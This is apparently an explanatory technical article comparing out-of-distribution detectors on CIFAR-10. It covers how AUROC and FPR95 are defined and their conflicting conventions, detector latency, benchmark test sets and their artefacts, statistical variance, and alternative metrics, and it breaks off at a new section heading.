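# Out-of-distribution detectors on CIFAR-10: detection accuracy (FPR95 and AUROC) against inference latency

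## Post-hoc detectors and how AUROC, FPR95 and latency are defined

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that flags images belonging to none of a classifier's classes. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of these", so a network with labels only for horses and giraffes will label a picture of an elephant as one or the other (an example from *XOOD*, Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022). Researchers have published many OOD detectors, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is a standard dataset for comparing them. Most comparisons report two measures of accuracy, AUROC and FPR95. A few also report the time the detector adds per image, which matters when an answer is needed by a deadline, as in a moving car.

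### The classifier, the score and the threshold

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 1,000 test images each. They do not overlap. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A pickup truck is therefore outside the known classes of a CIFAR-10 classifier, even though it resembles two of them.

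A common choice of classifier is ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. Its input is 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of an image's 1,024 pixels, and one run through the layers is called a forward pass. The inputs to the last layer are called the penultimate features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses a ResNet-18 with 512 of them. The last layer is linear. For each of the ten classes, it computes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant, which gives a raw output called a logit. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all ten exponentials, so that the results add up to one and can be treated as probabilities. The largest of them is the classifier's confidence. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty detection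 methods, reports an average accuracy of 95.06% on the ten known classes across three training runs of ResNet-18.

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same distribution as the training data, which here means images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues use labels to separate ID from out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Apples and mountains are OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because none of its classes is correct for them. A blurry photograph of a dog is still ID because "dog" is the correct label.

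A post-hoc detector works on a trained classifier without changing its weights. It reduces what the network computes for an image (the logits, the features or both) to a single number, the score. Here a high score means the image looks ID, and the detector accepts every image whose score is at or above a cut-off, the threshold, and rejects the rest. Some papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, reverse the sign so that a high score means the image looks OOD. The choice of sign doesn't affect the results, but it is easy to misread code without checking which one it uses.

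### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never met

The obvious score is the network's confidence, but it is less informative than it looks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, attribute this to the training objective. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs needs features that differ between the two, and nothing in its training discourages it from giving an airplane features like a cat's. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of the cats. A detector that measures distances between features rated an image from the training classes as more likely to be in-distribution than a dog in 53.7% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

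Softmax adds another difficulty because exponentials grow fast, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. If two logits are 5 and 3 and the other eight are zero, the top class gets a probability of 84%. Doubling every logit raises this to 98% without changing the ranking. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

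Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that networks built on the ReLU operation, which replaces negative values with zero, can become almost certain of a class regardless of what the image shows. ResNet-18 is one such network. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by a growing factor, the scaled image eventually stays within a single region. Each logit then changes linearly with the factor. Unless classes tie exactly for the largest slope, the gap between one class's logit and the others grows without limit, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

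The theorem does not strictly cover real images, because pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network, which was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photographs of street numbers (the SVHN data set) and 82.5% on smoothed noise. The network should not be 80% confident that a house number is a frog or a ship, but that is still about fifteen points below its average for CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses this kind of gap to rank images against each other, which can work even when the confidence values mean little on their own.

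Li and colleagues doubt that any such ranking can completely separate known from unknown images. A classifier assigns lower confidence to a known (ID) image that is hard to label, perhaps because it contains two objects, and high confidence to an unknown image that happens to share the features that distinguish one class. They conclude that no detector that uses only the features or logits of a standard classifier can avoid every error. They grant that these detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, so their argument is about a limit on accuracy, which depends on which unknown images appear.

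### The ROC curve and AUROC

Evaluating a detector requires a score for each image in an ID test set and an OOD test set. For now, ID is the positive class. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that it wrongly accepts. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

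AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 50%, and scoring every ID image above every OOD image gives 100%. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends on the threshold and on the mix of images. If 99 of 100 images are ID, a detector that accepts every image is right 99% of the time.

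Some made-up scores show how the measures behave. Of twenty ID images, one scores 0.40, one scores 0.80 and eighteen score 0.90. Of twenty OOD images, fourteen score 0.50 and six score 0.85. Because there are only five distinct scores, only five thresholds need to be considered.

| Accept scores of at least | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
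| 0.85 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 0.80 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 0.50 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| 0.40 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image at 0.40 outscores no OOD image, the one at 0.80 outscores the fourteen at 0.50, and each of the eighteen at 0.90 outscores all twenty. AUROC is therefore (0 + 14 + 360)/400 = 374/400, or 93.5%. This equals the area under the ROC curve, where the true positive rate is 90% while FPR goes from 0 to 30% and 95% for the remaining 70%, giving 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.935.

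### FPR95 and its two conventions

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the single threshold where the true-positive rate reaches 95%, and lower is better. This definition does not specify which class is positive, and papers differ on the choice.

Sun and colleagues count ID images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. In the example, a threshold of 0.80 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images and also the six OOD images at 0.85, which gives an ID-positive FPR95 of 6/20, or 30%. Berglind and colleagues report the complement, the true-negative rate at 95% TPR. They list 40.2% for the softmax baseline on street numbers, with a DenseNet as the CIFAR-10 classifier, which corresponds to an ID-positive FPR95 of 59.8%.

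Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, on the grounds that machine learning usually treats the anomaly as the positive case. FPR95 is then the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, it has to catch at least nineteen of twenty. Any threshold catches either all six of the OOD images at 0.85 or none of them, so the detector must catch all twenty, which requires a threshold above 0.85. It then also rejects the ID images at 0.40 and 0.80, so the OOD-positive FPR95 is 2/20, or 10%.

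Ties like this one are rare with real scores, but code has to handle them. The FPR95 function in TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* labels OOD images 1 and ID images 0, then picks the threshold whose recall is closest to 95%. Here the choice is between 70% and 100%, so it picks 100% and also returns an FPR95 of 10%.

The same forty scores thus yield an FPR95 of 30% or 10%, depending on which class is positive, while AUROC is 93.5% either way. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that making OOD the positive class means multiplying all scores by −1. If S is the score of an ID image and E the score of an OOD image, the probability that S > E equals the probability that −E > −S, so AUROC does not change.

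On the graph, swapping the positive class moves a point with FPR x and TPR y to FPR 1 − y and TPR 1 − x. This reflects the curve across the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the area under it, the AUROC, stays the same. FPR95 can change because it depends on a different part of the curve in each case, and a curve can be good in one part and bad in the other. On the original axes, the ID-positive figure comes from the top of the curve, where TPR is 95%, and the OOD-positive figure comes from the left edge, where FPR is at most 5%.

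It can be so bad that the choice of convention decides which of two detectors wins. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated scores for several imaginary detectors, two of which share an AUROC of 84.68%:

| Simulated detector | ID images rejected when it catches 95% of OOD images | OOD images accepted when it accepts 95% of ID images |
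|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | 60.8% | 46.5% |
| Model 8 | 46.3% | 80.1% |

Model 8 wins under the OOD-positive convention but loses badly under the ID-positive one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues constructed these extreme cases as illustrations, but published CIFAR-10 tables use both conventions, often under the same column heading.

The conventions also differ in how practical they are for deployment. Sun and colleagues note that their threshold comes from ID data alone. An operator can therefore set it in advance and keep it. The OOD-positive threshold changes with the OOD images in the test set, and in real use nobody has a representative sample of the OOD inputs a detector will meet. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue for a single threshold across all OOD sets for this reason. They tried it with ODIN, which uses softmax confidence. At a threshold that rejected 5% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN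 missed 4.3% of the OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, and 50.9% of the street numbers.

### What the two errors cost

When a detector accepts an unknown object, the classifier's label goes forward as if it were valid. A model for skin lesions might meet a condition outside its training set and return a confident diagnosis of something else, with no sign that a doctor should look again. Rejecting a valid image discards a correct answer and triggers a fallback. Hein and colleagues mention other sensors taking over in a vehicle and a doctor checking the diagnosis. These fallbacks can take up the doctor's time or slow the car down unnecessarily. If false alarms are frequent enough, people may also stop paying attention to them.

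The number of errors a detector makes depends on how common OOD images are, which AUROC and FPR95 do not measure. Suppose the detector from the worked example receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. With the threshold at 0.80, it rejects 495 valid images and accepts 30 OOD ones. At 0.90, it rejects 990 valid images and accepts no OOD ones. The stricter threshold therefore catches 30 more OOD images but rejects 495 more valid ones, about 16 for each extra OOD image caught. If half of the 10,000 images were OOD, the same change would catch 1,500 more OOD images and reject 250 more valid ones. A hospital and a photo-sorting app could reasonably choose different thresholds based on these figures.

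### Latency, setup time and memory

Latency is the time it takes to classify and score one image. Added latency is the extra time due to the detector. If the classifier alone takes T₀ milliseconds and the classifier with its detector takes T, the added latency is T − T₀, or (T − T₀)/T₀ as a fraction of the classifier's time. In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2023) measured 0.53 ms per image for a CIFAR-10 classifier alone and 1.95 ms with a nearest-neighbour detector, using a Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The detector therefore added 1.42 ms, or 268%.

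Latency figures depend on where timing starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues time from when the network receives its input to when the scores come out, which excludes data loading. They also time batches of 200 images, so their measurements reflect throughput, the number of images a system handles per second. If a batch of 200 takes 100 ms, the throughput is 2,000 images per second and the average time is 0.5 ms per image, but no image has a result until the full 100 ms have passed. The average is the relevant measure for sorting an archive, but a car needs each result quickly, so the 100 ms wait matters more there.

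Setup happens once, before deployment, and adds nothing to latency. For some detectors it includes tuning settings, which can require extra data. For their nearest-neighbour detector, Sun and colleagues run the training images through the network once and store the features. Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 training images takes 25.6 million numbers, or about 102 megabytes at four bytes each. That is little for a server but possibly a lot for a small device. Zhang and colleagues found very few papers that consider time or memory at all. They also say that stored features of training images expose a system to privacy attacks.

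Most of the time that detectors add comes from four kinds of work.

Some detectors compute their score from the ten logits that the forward pass has already produced. Taking the maximum of the logits or summing their exponentials adds a few dozen operations to the many millions in the network. Liu and Qin measured a latency of 0.53 ms both for the plain classifier and for the classifier with a softmax-confidence detector.

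The latency of a detector that compares an image's features with stored features depends on how much it has stored. Comparing against one average vector per class takes ten distance calculations. Searching all the training images takes 50,000, which accounts for the 1.42 ms above.

Some detectors need a backward pass, which runs the computation backwards through the network, as in training, to find how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. ODIN uses the result to alter the image a little and then makes a second forward pass. It took 1.34 ms in Liu and Qin's test, less than the nearest-neighbour search. The added time depends on the hardware. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) gives times for a CIFAR-10 ResNet processing one image at a time. On a CPU, classification and scoring took about 23 ms, and altering the input alone took 250 ms. On a GPU, the figures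 were about 4 ms and 15 ms, so altering the input took roughly four times as long as classification and scoring, compared with roughly eleven times on the CPU.

Some detectors run the network on several altered copies of an image, or refine an estimate step by step until it converges, so their latency grows with the number of rounds. Liu and Qin tried a step-by-step search for the smallest change in an image's features that would alter the classifier's decision. It took 992.2 ms per image, about 1,870 times as long as the classifier. A car at 30 metres per second travels about 30 metres in that time, compared with about 4 centimetres in the 1.42 ms that the nearest-neighbour search adds.

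## The CIFAR-10 test sets and the size of difference they can show

A detector's AUROC and FPR95 on CIFAR-10 depend on which OOD images it has to reject, and researchers have never agreed on a common set. Zhang and colleagues charted the test data used in more than a hundred papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern.

### The older suite

Many papers use the same five test sets: SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN and LSUN. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and Textures contains 5,640 pictures of surfaces and patterns. The other three contain scenes, such as bedrooms and beaches. Researchers crop or shrink all the images to 32×32 pixels to match CIFAR-10.

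Nearly all of this is far-OOD, meaning that the images (house numbers, for example) differ from CIFAR-10 both in content and in low-level statistics such as colour and sharpness. Near-OOD images are harder to detect because they show objects outside the ten classes, photographed in much the same way. In *OpenOOD*, the 2022 benchmark that v1.5 extends, Yang, Wang and colleagues complained that some papers report only the sets on which their method does well. They added that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, where a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% means little.

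Some of the older sets are also easy to detect because shrinking left artefacts in their images. LSUN and Tiny ImageNet each circulate in a cropped and a shrunken version. Software that shrinks a large photograph to 32×32 pixels without smoothing it first leaves jagged edges and speckle, which CIFAR-10 images lack. A score that responds to these artefacts will separate the two sets whatever the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues left the shrunken versions out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the artefacts make detection trivial, citing a 2020 paper by Tack and colleagues.

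iSUN may have a similar problem, to judge from figures in Liu and Qin. iSUN and Places365 both consist of scenes. Yet a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from each class average, accepted 7.6% of the iSUN images and 85.9% of the Places365 images at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10. Content can hardly explain a gap that wide, but differences in image processing might.

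ODIN's results on Tiny ImageNet are odd in the same way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.1% on Tiny ImageNet but only 89.9% on street numbers, although photographs of objects should be harder than digits to tell from CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found that ODIN averaged 82.9% over CIFAR-100 and a cleaned version of Tiny ImageNet. The two groups used different networks and settings, so artefacts are only one possible cause of the difference.

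With so few test sets, a single one can determine the ranking. On the four sets Liu and Qin use (SVHN, iSUN, Places365 and Textures), the Mahalanobis detector ranks fourth of seven, with an average FPR95 of 36.4%. Without Places365, its average would be 19.9% and it would rank first by six percentage points.

### OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 has six OOD sets for CIFAR-10. The near-OOD group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 include wolves, buses and the pickup trucks that CIFAR-10 leaves out. Both CIFAR sets come from the Tiny Images collection, so picture quality and style barely help a detector tell them apart. The far-OOD group is MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365.

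Some images in these sets belong to CIFAR-10 classes. For example, a photograph of a harbour full of ships isn't OOD for a classifier with a ship class. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. If 1,203 of 10,000 "OOD" images were ID, a perfect detector would score them like any other ID image and accept 95% of them. Its ID-positive FPR95 would then be about 11% and its AUROC about 94%.

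Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier papers often tuned them on the same OOD images they used for testing. Zhang and colleagues reserve 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning, and keep the setting that gives the best AUROC on those. The reserved Tiny ImageNet images cover 20 classes that do not appear in the test data. The remaining 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images serve as the ID test set.

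OpenOOD v1.5 reports the average and standard deviation over three training runs of the classifier, while the 2022 version used a single run. v1.5 also has SVHN in place of FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The 2022 version counted ID images as positive, but v1.5 counts OOD images as positive, so FPR95 measures a different quantity in each version.

"Near" and "far" also depend on the measure used. Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 sets by content. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to compute four distances between CIFAR-10 and each OOD set. They then divided the sets into three groups with a clustering algorithm. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were in the near group, as in OpenOOD. SVHN (house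 numbers), iSUN and LSUN were in the middle group, and Places365 (landscapes) and Textures were in the far group.

The average over the six sets also depends on how they are weighted, because the near-OOD group has two sets and the far-OOD group has four. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, has an AUROC of 88.7% on near-OOD and 93.5% on far-OOD. Its average is 91.9% if every set counts equally and 91.1% if the two groups count equally. A paper that reports one overall figure has to state which average it used.

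Both suites use clean CIFAR-10 photographs as ID images, but a camera in the field won't produce images this clean. Liu and Qin repeated their test with ID images mildly corrupted by blur, noise or other effects. Their detector's average AUROC fell from 94.2% to 91.9%, and to 90.9% at the next level of corruption.

### Two experiments behind most of the comparisons

Liu and Qin measured detection accuracy and latency on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested more detectors, and on harder OOD images, but timed the detectors only on ImageNet, with larger images and a larger network.

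| | Liu and Qin | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-18, 94.21% accurate | ResNet-18, 95.06% accurate on average |
| Training | 100 epochs, learning rate cut in three steps | 100 epochs, learning rate lowered gradually |
| Training runs | One set of figures, no spread | Three, with standard deviations |
| ID test images | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| OOD sets | SVHN, iSUN, Places365, Textures | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
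| Positive class for FPR95 | ID | OOD |
| Timing | Per image, Tesla T4 | None on CIFAR-10 |

The two groups also chose detector settings differently. Liu and Qin used fixed values for ODIN and the nearest-neighbour detector, and tuned the Mahalanobis detector on images they had altered to fool the classifier. Zhang and colleagues searched for settings on their reserved images. This difference does not affect detectors without settings, such as softmax confidence.

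Liu and Qin also tested detectors on a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, with an accuracy of 94.53%. On the same four OOD sets, the nearest-neighbour detector's average FPR95 fell from 33.7% on ResNet-18 to 18.3% on DenseNet, while the average for softmax confidence fell only from 60.8% to 54.2%. The two networks also differed in which detector had the lowest average FPR95. A ranking from one ResNet-18 is therefore only weak evidence of how detectors rank on other networks.

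### What the FPR95 convention does to published figures

Softmax confidence on SVHN appears in both experiments. The second row comes from the online results sheet that accompanies OpenOOD v1.5.

| Softmax confidence on SVHN | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Qin | 91.29% | 59.51% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 91.46% | 25.82% |

The two classifiers' FPR95 figures measure different errors. The first classifier's 59.51% is the share of street numbers that the detector accepts, while the second's 25.82% is the share of CIFAR-10 images that it rejects. The figures therefore don't show that the second classifier has less than half the error of the first, and the AUROCs differ by only 0.17 points.

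Liu and Qin state the ID-positive convention in an appendix on an ImageNet experiment. Their CIFAR-10 table almost certainly follows it too, because they copied one row of the table from Sun and colleagues, who use the same convention.

The classifiers also differ, so the convention may not account for all of the 34-point gap. If ID and OOD scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the ROC curve would be symmetric and both conventions would give the same FPR95, about 39% for an AUROC of 91.3%. The published figures lie well above and below 39%, as they would if the curve were asymmetric.

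Both figures could come from the same asymmetric ROC curve, so the convention alone could explain the whole gap. With ID as the positive class, Liu and Qin's figure is the point where FPR is 59.5% and TPR is 95%, and Zhang and colleagues' figure is the point where FPR is 5% and TPR is 74.2%. The area under straight lines joining these points to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners is 87%, and a curve slightly above those lines can reach 91%.

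The choice of classifier can still change FPR95 considerably. With a DenseNet, Liu and Qin measured an FPR95 of 47.2% for softmax confidence on SVHN, 12.6 points below the 59.8% that Berglind and colleagues measured with their DenseNet under the same convention. Separating the effects of convention and classifier on the 34-point gap exactly would require computing both conventions on one classifier. FPR95s from the two experiments behind that gap should never be compared with each other, but their AUROCs for a shared OOD set can be compared roughly.

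### How much the figures vary by chance

Training a network twice with the same recipe gives two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. How much this affects the results varies widely between detectors. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD results over three runs. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the average, calculated from the standard deviation assuming the results are normally distributed.

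| Detector | Average AUROC | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64% | 0.20 | ±0.5 |
| ODIN | 82.87% | 1.85 | ±4.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20% | 2.40 | ±6.0 |

The intervals are wide because three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. This hardly matters for the nearest-neighbour detector. ODIN and Mahalanobis distance, however, differ by 1.33 points on average, which is too small a difference to tell which is better from three runs.

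All the post-hoc detectors in the benchmark run on the same three classifiers. If one classifier is unusually bad for two detectors, the difference between their scores changes less than either score does. The intervals above therefore overstate the uncertainty about a difference when two detectors' scores rise and fall together. Checking how often this happens requires the results of each run, because the averages and standard deviations don't show it.

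Even with the classifier fixed, a different sample of test images would give a slightly different result. If a detector rejects 30% of 9,000 ID images at a fixed threshold, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 9,000), or about 0.5 percentage points.

This is too optimistic for FPR95, because the threshold is also an estimate. Under the OOD-positive convention, it is set using the OOD images. With 5,640 Textures images, the actual recall has a standard error of 0.29 points around the intended 95%. Near an FPR95 of 30%, if the scores follow two normal distributions with equal variance, each extra point of recall raises the false positive rate by about 3.4 points. The threshold therefore adds an error of about 1.0 point, which combines with the 0.5 points from the ID images to give a total of about 1.1 points. For SVHN, which has 26,032 test images, the total is about 0.7 points.

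AUROC is steadier than FPR95. For an AUROC of 90% and about 10,000 images each from inside and outside the distribution, a standard approximation gives a standard error of a little over 0.2 points, close to the nearest-neighbour detector's spread over training runs. Differences between detectors also tend to be smaller in AUROC. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a drop in AUROC from 93.75% to 92.75% corresponds to a rise in FPR95 from 30% to about 34%, so a one-point lead in AUROC can reflect the same difference between detectors as a four-point lead in FPR95.

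The three best detectors on Liu and Qin's ordinarily trained ResNet-18 have average AUROCs of 94.05%, 94.15% and 94.20%. Liu and Qin don't report how much these figures vary across training runs, but the smallest standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues report for any post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10 is 0.14, so the order of the three could easily change with another run. Their average FPR95s span 2.6 points, which looks more decisive but comes from the same scores on the same classifier. Softmax confidence trails all three by about four points of AUROC and at least 27 points of FPR95, far too much to attribute to chance.

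### Gains that come from recognising the dataset

Fitting part of a detector on OOD images introduces a different kind of error, which more training runs and more test images cannot remove. To guard against it, researchers usually fit on some images from an OOD set and test on others from the same set. This prevents the detector from scoring well by memorising individual images, but the detector can still learn what is peculiar to that set, such as the look of street numbers.

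Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this matters. They split each OOD set into halves and fitted each detector twice, once using one half of the set and once using only the other OOD sets. They tested both versions on the remaining half and call the difference in AUROC the inflation.

The experiments used eleven public ImageNet classifiers and six architectures trained three times each on CIFAR-100. They did not include CIFAR-10 classifiers, but OpenOOD uses the same OOD sets for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as an OOD set. The detectors ranged from a formula with no fitted parameters, based on an image's distances to the class averages, to a linear fit on the whole feature vector.

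| What the fit uses | ImageNet: same OOD set | ImageNet: new OOD set | CIFAR-100: same OOD set | CIFAR-100: new OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| 13 summary numbers | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| The whole feature vector | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

Fitting the whole feature vector appears to add almost 14 points on CIFAR-100, but on an OOD set not used in the fitting, the result is 6 points worse than with no fitting.

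Lee and Kang tested whether the inflation comes from ordinary overfitting, where a model has too many parameters (adjustable numbers) for its data. They gave a small neural network the same 13 inputs and raised its parameter count from 13 to 540,000. The inflation rose by only 1.6 points, and performance on new OOD sets fell by 0.3.

The kind of input mattered more. The input for each image was a list of its distances to all the class averages. One version kept the list in class order, so the fit could learn that a certain OOD set tends to lie near, say, the third class. The other sorted the distances by size, which keeps every number but hides which class each distance belongs to. The list in class order inflated AUROC by 16.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.3 on ImageNet, and the sorted list inflated it by 6.8 and 3.1. The direction was the same for all 17 architectures.

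A geometric formula accounts for most of this. It uses two arrows in feature space, both starting at the average ID image. The first ends at the average image of the OOD set under test, and the second ends at the average of the remaining OOD sets. A linear fit on the set under test points along the first arrow, and a fit on the other sets points along the second. Separation is the distance between the ID and OOD score averages in standard deviations. If L is the length of the first arrow, in units of the features' own spread, and θ is the angle between the arrows, the loss of separation is L(1 − cos θ). If every OOD set lay in the same direction from the ID images, θ would be zero and no separation would be lost.

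Among 13 inputs on ImageNet, summary numbers that hide the classes had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.891, while random projections of the features, which expose the classes, had 0.55 and 0.403. The arrow for random projections is a third as long, but the formula gives it nearly twice the loss (roughly 0.33 against 0.18) because its direction differs more from those of the other OOD sets. Over 274 combinations of input and ImageNet classifier, the predicted loss had a correlation of 0.975 with the measured loss.

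The test on new sets may understate what fitting can achieve, since a benchmark has only five or six OOD sets to fit on. Lee and Kang found that the inflation shrank with each set they added and was still shrinking when they had no more to add. A fit on dozens of varied sources might keep more of its gain on new sets. Lee and Kang also tried only linear fits and one type of neural network.

Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set probably doesn't inflate a detector's CIFAR-10 results much. When Lee and Kang did this, the inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100. Inflation was a concern because the CIFAR validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the near-OOD test sets. A detector that learns a whole set of weights from OOD images needs to be tested on a source not used for fitting.

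### Other ways to score a detector

AUROC and FPR95 do not measure whether the classifier's label is right. Measures from selective classification, where a system may decline to answer, can count both misclassified images and accepted OOD images as errors. Coverage is the share of all images that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images that count as errors. AURC is the area under the curve of risk against coverage. AUGRC replaces risk with the share of all images that are accepted and count as errors. Lower is better for both AURC and AUGRC.

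In the worked example of twenty ID and twenty OOD images, a threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 ID and 6 OOD images. If the classifier labels every ID image correctly, coverage is 25/40, or 62.5%. Risk is 6/25, or 24%, and the version of risk used in AUGRC is 6/40, or 15%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors by these two measures on CIFAR-10 and three other ID sets. They used two classifiers. They trained the first, a convolutional network called VGG-13, from scratch. The second was a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and they fine-tuned it after large-scale pretraining. They dropped the ID images that the classifier got wrong, to keep classification mistakes out of the OOD results.

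That choice makes AUGRC less of an alternative than it seems. It equals the probability that, of two images drawn at random, the first is OOD and scores higher than the second. If π is the share of OOD images in the test, this works out as

AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

In the worked example, π is 0.5 and AUROC is 0.935, so AUGRC is 0.141. For a given classifier and OOD set, π is fixed, so AUGRC ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does. Differences in AUGRC between OOD sets mostly reflect the sizes of the sets. Among CIFAR-10 detectors that don't use repeated passes through the network, the best AUGRC was 0.287 on SVHN and 0.088 on Textures. With about 9,500 correctly classified ID images, even a perfect detector would score about 0.268 on SVHN and 0.069 on Textures. AURC has no simple link to AUROC, because it gives extra weight to mistakes among the most confident images.

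Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the detectors separately for each combination of OOD set, training method and measure, then tested whether the ranks differed more consistently than chance would explain. They report groups of detectors statistically tied for first place rather than a single winner. On VGG-13, logit-based scores did well on near-OOD images, and scores based on feature geometry did well on more distant ones. GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient, was one of the most consistent detectors on the Vision Transformer. But on ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues found it barely better than chance on near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 54.9%.

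Ranks don't show how large the differences are, so a detector that wins narrowly every time looks the same as one that wins by ten points. The study also leaves out latency, which the authors acknowledge could change the order in practice.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to AUROC for another reason. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show how precisely an operator must set the threshold. Three of their simulated detectors separate ID from OOD images perfectly, which gives each an AUROC of 100%. Almost any threshold works for one of them because its two groups of scores lie far apart, but in another the groups almost touch, and a small error in the threshold would misclassify many images.

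Their proposed measure is the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. It uses scores between 0 and 1, where high means OOD. The share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted are each plotted against the threshold, and AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves. A detector that gives every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1 gets 0%, and a useless one gets 50%. The three simulated detectors with perfect AUROC get 5.2%, 42.7% and 29.5%.

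The first area equals the average ID score and the second equals one minus the average OOD score. AUTC is therefore (1 − D)/2, where D is the average OOD score minus the average ID score. This makes AUTC depend on how the scores are scaled, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list as a limitation. If every ID image scores 0.4 and every OOD image 0.6, AUTC is 40%. Stretching the scale so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1 lowers it to 0%, though the detector can still make the same decisions. Many post-hoc scores are distances or sums of logits with no natural upper limit, so their AUTC would depend on how they are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1.

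Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows that a detector with a better AUTC can perform worse at a usable threshold. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a method that changes how the network is built and trained. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had the better AUTC (26.4% against 33.6%), but ODIN had the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%). At the threshold that rejects 5% of CIFAR-10 images, SNGP missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images and ODIN missed 4.3%.

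The single threshold they argue for is a better basis for comparison. They also set ODIN's threshold at the value that made its two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, then kept it fixed for the other datasets. ODIN then rejected 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images and missed 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet, 1.9% of LSUN and 17.0% of the street numbers. SNGP, with its threshold set the same way, rejected 16.2% of CIFAR-10 images and missed 3.2%, 0.9% and 0.8% of the same three datasets. An operator can weigh these errors directly, and rescaling the scores doesn't change them.

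## Softmax confidence, energy and ODIN

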